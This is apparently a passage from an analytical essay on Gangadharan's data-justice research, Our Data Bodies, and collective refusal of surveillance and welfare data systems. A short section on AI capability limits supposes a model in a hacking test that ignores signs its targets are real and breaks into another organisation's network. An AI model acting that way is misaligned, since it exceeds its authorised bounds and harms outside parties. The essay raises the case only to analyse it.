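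Campaigners have already faced the problem of who takes part. Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, from April 2026, concerns the Advisory Forum, which is supposed to let outside groups advise on the Act. The signatories include Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group that took part in the 2017–18 interviews. Gangadharan's research on the FCC suggests that officials may also ignore the forum after setting it up.

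Other critics have objected to how much attention governments give to catastrophic risk. Before the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, more than 100 organisations said in a letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that it was "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of advanced AI, according to UNI Global Union, one of the signatories. They complained that the summit had sidelined the communities and workers most affected by AI. Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023) names Amnesty International, Liberty and Privacy International among the signatories. The letter does not establish whether Gangadharan shares these views.

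### A test case: limits on AI capability

Under one hypothetical agreement, the leading AI companies would limit how far their systems may exceed human ability, so that humans stay in control. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits might be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

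Fraser's theory suggests asking what harm this plan is meant to prevent, who suffers it and who decides. The harm is humans losing control of AI. A limit on capability would do little about unfair welfare decisions, because software far below the limit can make them. The companies could fairly reply that they were addressing a different problem and that other laws can deal with welfare software.

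"Human control" of AI always means control by particular people. A police force in full control of a powerful AI could use it to build a better register of Roma, and the people on the register would have no more control than before. Describing the people at risk as humanity as a whole, much as digital rights groups spoke of "everyone", overlooks the difference between these two groups.

The companies would set the limits among themselves. Outsiders would find it hard to take part, since few people know what a given perplexity score means for their lives. Someone who shares Gangadharan's concerns could therefore support limits on AI and still want governments and affected communities to help set them.

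These questions are less helpful when the harm comes from a model's own behaviour. For example, a company might test how well a model can break into computer systems. The company tells the model that everything is a simulation, but a configuration mistake has connected the model to the internet. Despite signs that the systems are real, the model continues and breaks into another organisation's network.

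This could happen without anyone being prejudiced, and reforming the police or the welfare system would not prevent it. Gangadharan and Niklas could answer that an institution would be at fault here too, because a company chose to run the test and set it up badly. They also say explicitly that decentering technology does not devalue technical work. Better oversight of AI companies might well catch the configuration mistake, but engineers would still have to find out why the model ignored the signs that the systems were real.

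## Refusing data systems and building community power

The European study recorded professional campaigners' views on data systems. Most of Gangadharan's evidence from people assessed by such systems comes from Our Data Bodies, whose interviewees described how the systems affected them and how they responded. She drew on their answers for her idea of *refusal*, which means declining, alone or with others, to accept a data system on its operators' terms.

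### Our Data Bodies

The team's five members were Gangadharan, in London; Virginia Eubanks, her co-editor on *Data and Discrimination*; Tamika Lewis, in Charlotte, North Carolina; Tawana Petty, in Detroit; and Mariella Saba, in Los Angeles. According to Allied Media Projects' *Our Data Bodies*, they studied how data systems affect people leaving prison, fair housing, public assistance and community development.

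Their method was participatory. They organised and trained people in the neighbourhoods they studied, and interpreted the interviews collectively. Their interim report, *Reclaiming our data* (Petty, Saba and colleagues, 2018), drew on nearly 135 in-depth interviews with residents of the three cities' most marginalised neighbourhoods. By the following year they had done nearly 140.

Interviewees in all three cities said they had to hand over personal information to meet basic needs. They connected data collection with losing benefits, housing and jobs, with heavier policing, and with family separation through prison, deportation or foster care. Some were resigned to this and others resisted. They wanted privacy, but they also wanted others to see and hear them "as whole human beings", so disappearing from every record would not have satisfied them.

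In her 2019 TEDxLondon talk, Gangadharan quoted one person from each city on what this was like. Jill, in Charlotte, had pleaded guilty in 2003 to writing worthless cheques. Almost fifteen years later, the conviction still made permanent work extremely hard to find, and nearly all of Jill's jobs had been temporary or contract work. Bebop, in Detroit, had gone through a foreclosure, a bankruptcy and a utility shutoff, and said that nearly all of it was "out there for everybody to see". Mika lived in public housing in Los Angeles, where tenants had to show every year that they were still poor. "It's actually made to keep you right where you are," Mika said.

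These accounts of living with a record are credible, but they do not isolate the effect of technology. An employer could have found Jill's conviction in a paper file, and Mika's annual review would be just as demeaning on a paper form. The cases therefore give stronger support to Gangadharan's view that institutions matter most than to her statement in the talk that technology worsens disadvantage in each city.

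Interviews like these can uncover harms that no agency counts and show how people understand the systems around them. Like the study of digital literacy classes, they cannot show how common the harms are. The team concluded that data follows their interviewees far longer than it follows more advantaged people, but they had no better-off group for comparison. Local organisers may win trust that a visiting academic would not, though people may also tell organisers what they think the organisers want to hear.

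### Power, not paranoia

*Digital defense playbook* (Gangadharan, Petty and colleagues, 2018) turned the project's workshops into activities in English and Spanish that other groups could run. Allied Media Projects traces the format to Lewis, who was inspired by interviewees and workshop participants in Charlotte to compile quick tips about data and algorithms after a 2017 conference. The book also contains tip sheets, residents' stories and guidance for facilitators.

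One of its figures is titled "Mapping your data self". A tenant drawing such a map might list the housing office, a benefits card, a clinic and a phone company, then try to work out which of them share information. Neighbours doing the same exercise may know of links the tenant missed, or may have got one of these offices to change a decision.

The book's approach to community defence is called "power, not paranoia". Saba developed it in Los Angeles from conversations in the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which campaigns against surveillance by the city's police; the Los Angeles Community Action Network; and the community of Skid Row, a district where many homeless people live. Learning how much the police and the welfare office know may only make someone more frightened, so the organisers want people to learn about surveillance together and then act on it together. One of the book's main questions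 is how to talk about data collection in ways that ease the emotional and physical toll of profiling.

This is a sensible answer to the worry that privacy lessons will scare beginners away from the internet. How well it works is unclear. Allied Media Projects calls the tools "tried-and-tested" but does not report whether people felt less afraid or acted differently after a workshop.

### What counts as refusal

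In *Digital exclusion*, a chapter based partly on research with organisers and residents in Detroit, Gangadharan (2020) argued that digital exclusion, which people usually treat as a loss, can also be chosen. People exclude themselves when they refuse, reject or resist the terms that come with adopting a technology or living under its control. She thought that groups who did this together could gain political power, because they could imagine a different system and demand it. This reverses an assumption of her FCC research, that people outside the discussion needed a way in.

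The talk defines refusal much as the chapter does. People who refuse are "unwilling to accept data-driven systems in the terms and conditions" that governments or companies present to them. They are therefore refusing the terms, not necessarily the whole technology. In *Digital Exclusion*, a University of Cambridge lecture abstract, Gangadharan says explicitly that refusal is not anti-technology and does not imply rejecting devices or the internet altogether. For example, a tenant who objects to facial recognition at the front door may still want broadband.

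It can be hard to tell from outside whether people have refused a technology or lack access to it. A family that has no internet because no company serves its street, for example, has not refused anything. *Interdependent Navigation and Pragmatic Disengagement* (2025), a study of older Korean immigrants, attributes language-based non-use to the way designers exclude people, not to a lack of skill. By contrast, Zong (2025), in *Data Refusal in Conversation with List Projects 31*, warns computer scientists, who tend to assume that people who avoid a product only need an easier version, that some of these people may not want the product at all.

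Opting out differs from refusal because it limits people to the options the operator has chosen. A website may let visitors reject advertising cookies but keep every other record of their visit. Zong describes refusal as "saying no without being given permission to say no", which includes asking why a company offers only those options.

Regulation puts duties on the operator of a data system, but the people affected may have had no part in writing the rules. A legal ban stops a use, but officials can impose or lift one without consulting anybody. Refusal can still lead to a ban. In *From access and transparency to refusal*, James, Hynes and colleagues (2023) point to grassroots campaigns that led some American local governments to suspend the use of facial recognition.

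Gangadharan's examples fit her definition to different degrees. Some interviewees had left social media to avoid targeting and abuse. They rejected the terms, but if each person left individually, this would look much like ordinary opting out. Others fed systems "noise", misleading information that confuses them. This fits the definition well, because someone who gives a shop a false birthday keeps using the shop but rejects its demand for accurate data. Giving false information on a benefits form, however, could count as fraud.

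Sharing resources is a weaker example of refusal, since neighbours can lend each other money without objecting to any data system. It is better understood as something that helps people refuse. A person who can borrow from a neighbourhood fund can more easily turn down a payday lender that wants access to their bank records.

Gangadharan's idea of refusal includes correcting a false record. This is the hardest case because it looks like participation. Someone who disputes an error in a credit file gives the credit agency better data and accepts that lenders will go on using the file. On this view, though, the person is also refusing to let an institution define them. *Highlights from a Conversation on Digital Technology and Democratic Theory* (Siegel Family Endowment, 2021) summarises a 2021 event at which she said that people confronted data systems in ways that helped them survive, feel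 dignified and "set the record straight".

But if every correction counts as refusal, the term covers almost any complaint. It seems better to count a correction only when people also challenge who may keep the record or what others may do with it. Zong gives an example from Canada. Government health surveys had left out First Nations groups, who then got fewer of the resources that officials allocated using the data. The groups designed their own survey and told the government that they wanted to be understood through it. They took part in data collection while refusing the government's control of it.

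Correction also does not help people whose records are accurate. Jill had pleaded guilty, and the search result about the training-centre student's arrest was true. They needed employers to stop giving so much weight to old records.

### A right to refuse

Gangadharan bases her argument for a right of refusal on people's control over their own lives. In Los Angeles, a data-driven programme called the Coordinated Entry System helps decide who gets housing. When it turns someone down for unclear reasons, that person loses some of this control. In her LSE post, Gangadharan argued that neither fairer systems nor breaking up monopolies would restore it, because executives, engineers and officials would still make the choices. People already refuse in small ways every day, so she wants them to organise and treat refusal as part of active citizenship.

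Gangadharan does not make clear who would owe what to a person who used this right. Refusing a welfare office's scoring program does little for a claimant unless the office must still consider the claim, perhaps by having a caseworker decide it. She also calls for civil disobedience, which usually means accepting the risk of punishment, whereas a right would normally protect people from being punished.

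This gap is more serious because, as Gangadharan found earlier, poor people depend on the internet whatever they think of it. They can stay online and still contest the terms on which they use it, which is part of the answer. As James and colleagues put it, "Refusal is not absence." But people who depend on a system are also easy to punish for objecting to it.

James and colleagues' main example is "Robo-debt", an automated Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments. It calculated debts by inaccurate averaging, and recipients had to prove they did not owe the money. When people refused to respond, the government could take money from their income or send private debt collectors. Even those who appealed could lose money before their appeal was decided. The government's method was eventually ruled unlawful, but until then refusing it had mostly made things worse for recipients.

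Refugees may face a starker choice. In *Technological Refusal When Our Bodies Are at Stake*, an essay for Responsible Data, a network of data practitioners, Gangadharan wrote that the UN refugee agency had reported wide use of iris scanning in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Zambia and Malawi, and that scanning was spreading to food assistance. A right to refuse is little help to a family that must have its eyes scanned to eat, unless somebody provides food without the scan.

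Refusal can also conflict with the demand for more data about minorities, which is common among the European equality groups. The First Nations survey shows that a community can have both if it controls the collection. But not every group can run its own survey, and proving discrimination in schools or hiring usually requires figures on everyone else as well. In the recent essay *Building Community Power to Take Back Our Data*, Abazajian suggests that communities could withhold answers from surveys until conditions improve, and treats not answering the census as an existing form of refusal. This might give communities leverage over an agency that needs their answers, but an agency that would prefer to ignore them could use the missing data as an excuse.

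### Refusing together

A person who leaves a service may change very little. *Data Leverage* (2020), a paper on how the public can use its data to influence technology companies, notes that people who stop using a technology do not necessarily delete their data. Even if they do, a company with millions of users will hardly notice the loss of one person's data. The paper still describes people who leave in protest as potential recruits for a larger campaign.

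Gangadharan's best example of such a campaign is the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which had partnered with Our Data Bodies when the project began. After the press began to report on high-tech policing, the coalition researched the city's programmes and organised against them. By 2016 its members were disrupting Los Angeles Police Commission meetings every week. They requested public records and sued the city when it denied the requests, and in 2018 they demanded an audit. With local groups and academics, they also questioned the independence and reliability of research that the police had cited as evidence that PredPol, a crime prediction program, worked.

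According to Gangadharan, the coalition was instrumental in getting the city to suspend Operation LASER, a data-driven programme for finding and targeting offenders, and to pause its use of PredPol. She was describing a partner's success, and a suspension may not be permanent. But this is much stronger evidence for refusal than a person closing an account. It also shows that refusal can rely heavily on official procedures, since the coalition used hearings, records law and an audit to fight the programmes it rejected.

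*Data Refusal From Below* (Zong and Matias, 2023) offers four features for comparing such refusals: autonomy (how a refusal handles individual and collective interests), time (whether it reacts to past harm or prevents future harm), power (how far it makes change possible) and cost (whether it reduces or redistributes the penalties for those who refuse). Someone who quits a social network after months of abuse acts alone, after the harm, with little effect on the company, and bears the whole loss of contact with friends. The Los Angeles coalition acted for many people, responded to past policing and tried to prevent more of it, changed what the police did, and spread the work among its members.

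The four features are useful for planning because they draw attention to problems that people can overlook when they are enthusiastic, especially cost. They do not provide a way to weigh one feature against another. For example, a strike against a welfare system might have more power than a quiet workaround but also leave its participants unable to pay their rent.

James and colleagues argue that people with more secure positions should therefore do some of the refusing. Caseworkers may risk their jobs by refusing to use a program, but a claimant who refuses may have nothing to live on. They report that strikes by Swedish workers ended plans to automate decisions on social benefits, and that some British local governments stopped using algorithmic decision tools. But relying on staff to refuse leaves claimants dependent on their goodwill, which Zong and Matias want to avoid. Zong and Matias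 also warn that research focused on influential people can push aside the goals of those most affected.

Toronto residents opposed a plan by Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, to build a waterfront district full of sensors. Their campaign, #BlockSidewalk, grew from about 30 people to more than 1,000. Its members wanted to "put No on the table" during a consultation about how the project should work. The company withdrew in May 2020. James and colleagues treat this as a success for the campaign, but the company blamed pandemic-related business problems, so it is hard to say how much the residents achieved.

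Gangadharan found another example near her home, where residents had persuaded a London council to revoke planning permission for the online grocer Ocado's planned delivery depot behind her children's school. She saw the same fighting spirit in them as in her interviews. But the residents were worried about noise, light and air pollution, and would presumably have objected whatever technology the depot used. Counting their campaign as technological refusal would stretch the term to cover almost any dispute with a technology company.

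James and colleagues found no widespread collective refusal in social welfare, the area that concerned them most. More recent victories with a traceable link to Gangadharan's work are also hard to find. Abazajian's "data strikes" are a proposal, and the essay proposing them does not mention Gangadharan. In *From Data Activism to Activism in a Time of Data-Centrism*, Andrus, Ghoshal and Dasgupta (2025) studied how housing campaigners can resist pressure to put data at the centre of their politics, not how a community stopped a particular system.

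The idea has spread further. Zong and Matias cite Gangadharan's chapter, as does *Refusal in Data Ethics*, Chelsea Barabas's article on how people who build data systems can refuse harmful work. James and colleagues cite the participants in Our Data Bodies as an example of collective refusal. Activists have also used her work. One campaigner for a right to refuse harmful technology calls it "crucial" in Superrr's interview *technological progress should not be pursued and facilitated at all costs*.

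James and colleagues fear that if refusal becomes popular, companies and governments will adopt its language and then dismiss critics on the grounds that anyone can "just say no". In *The politics of data justice*, Akbari (2024) criticizes participatory data justice more broadly, arguing that it often offers people only a choice between leaving and speaking up. She objects that it pays little attention to authoritarian countries and assumes that people can decide freely, as if data systems had not already affected them. This criticism partly applies to Gangadharan, who told her London audience that "our refusal is about choice". Her emphasis on acting together helps answer it, but a group that meets openly to oppose police surveillance takes a much greater risk under a dictatorship than in Los Angeles.

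Collective refusal also takes time. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024), a paper on large AI models that developers adapt for many uses, supports giving communities more power to refuse such models altogether. It also warns that marginalised people may not want to spend their time and energy governing them. The Los Angeles coalition needed years of research, lawsuits and weekly meetings to stop two police programmes, and few people with insecure jobs and housing could do that for every system that affects them.
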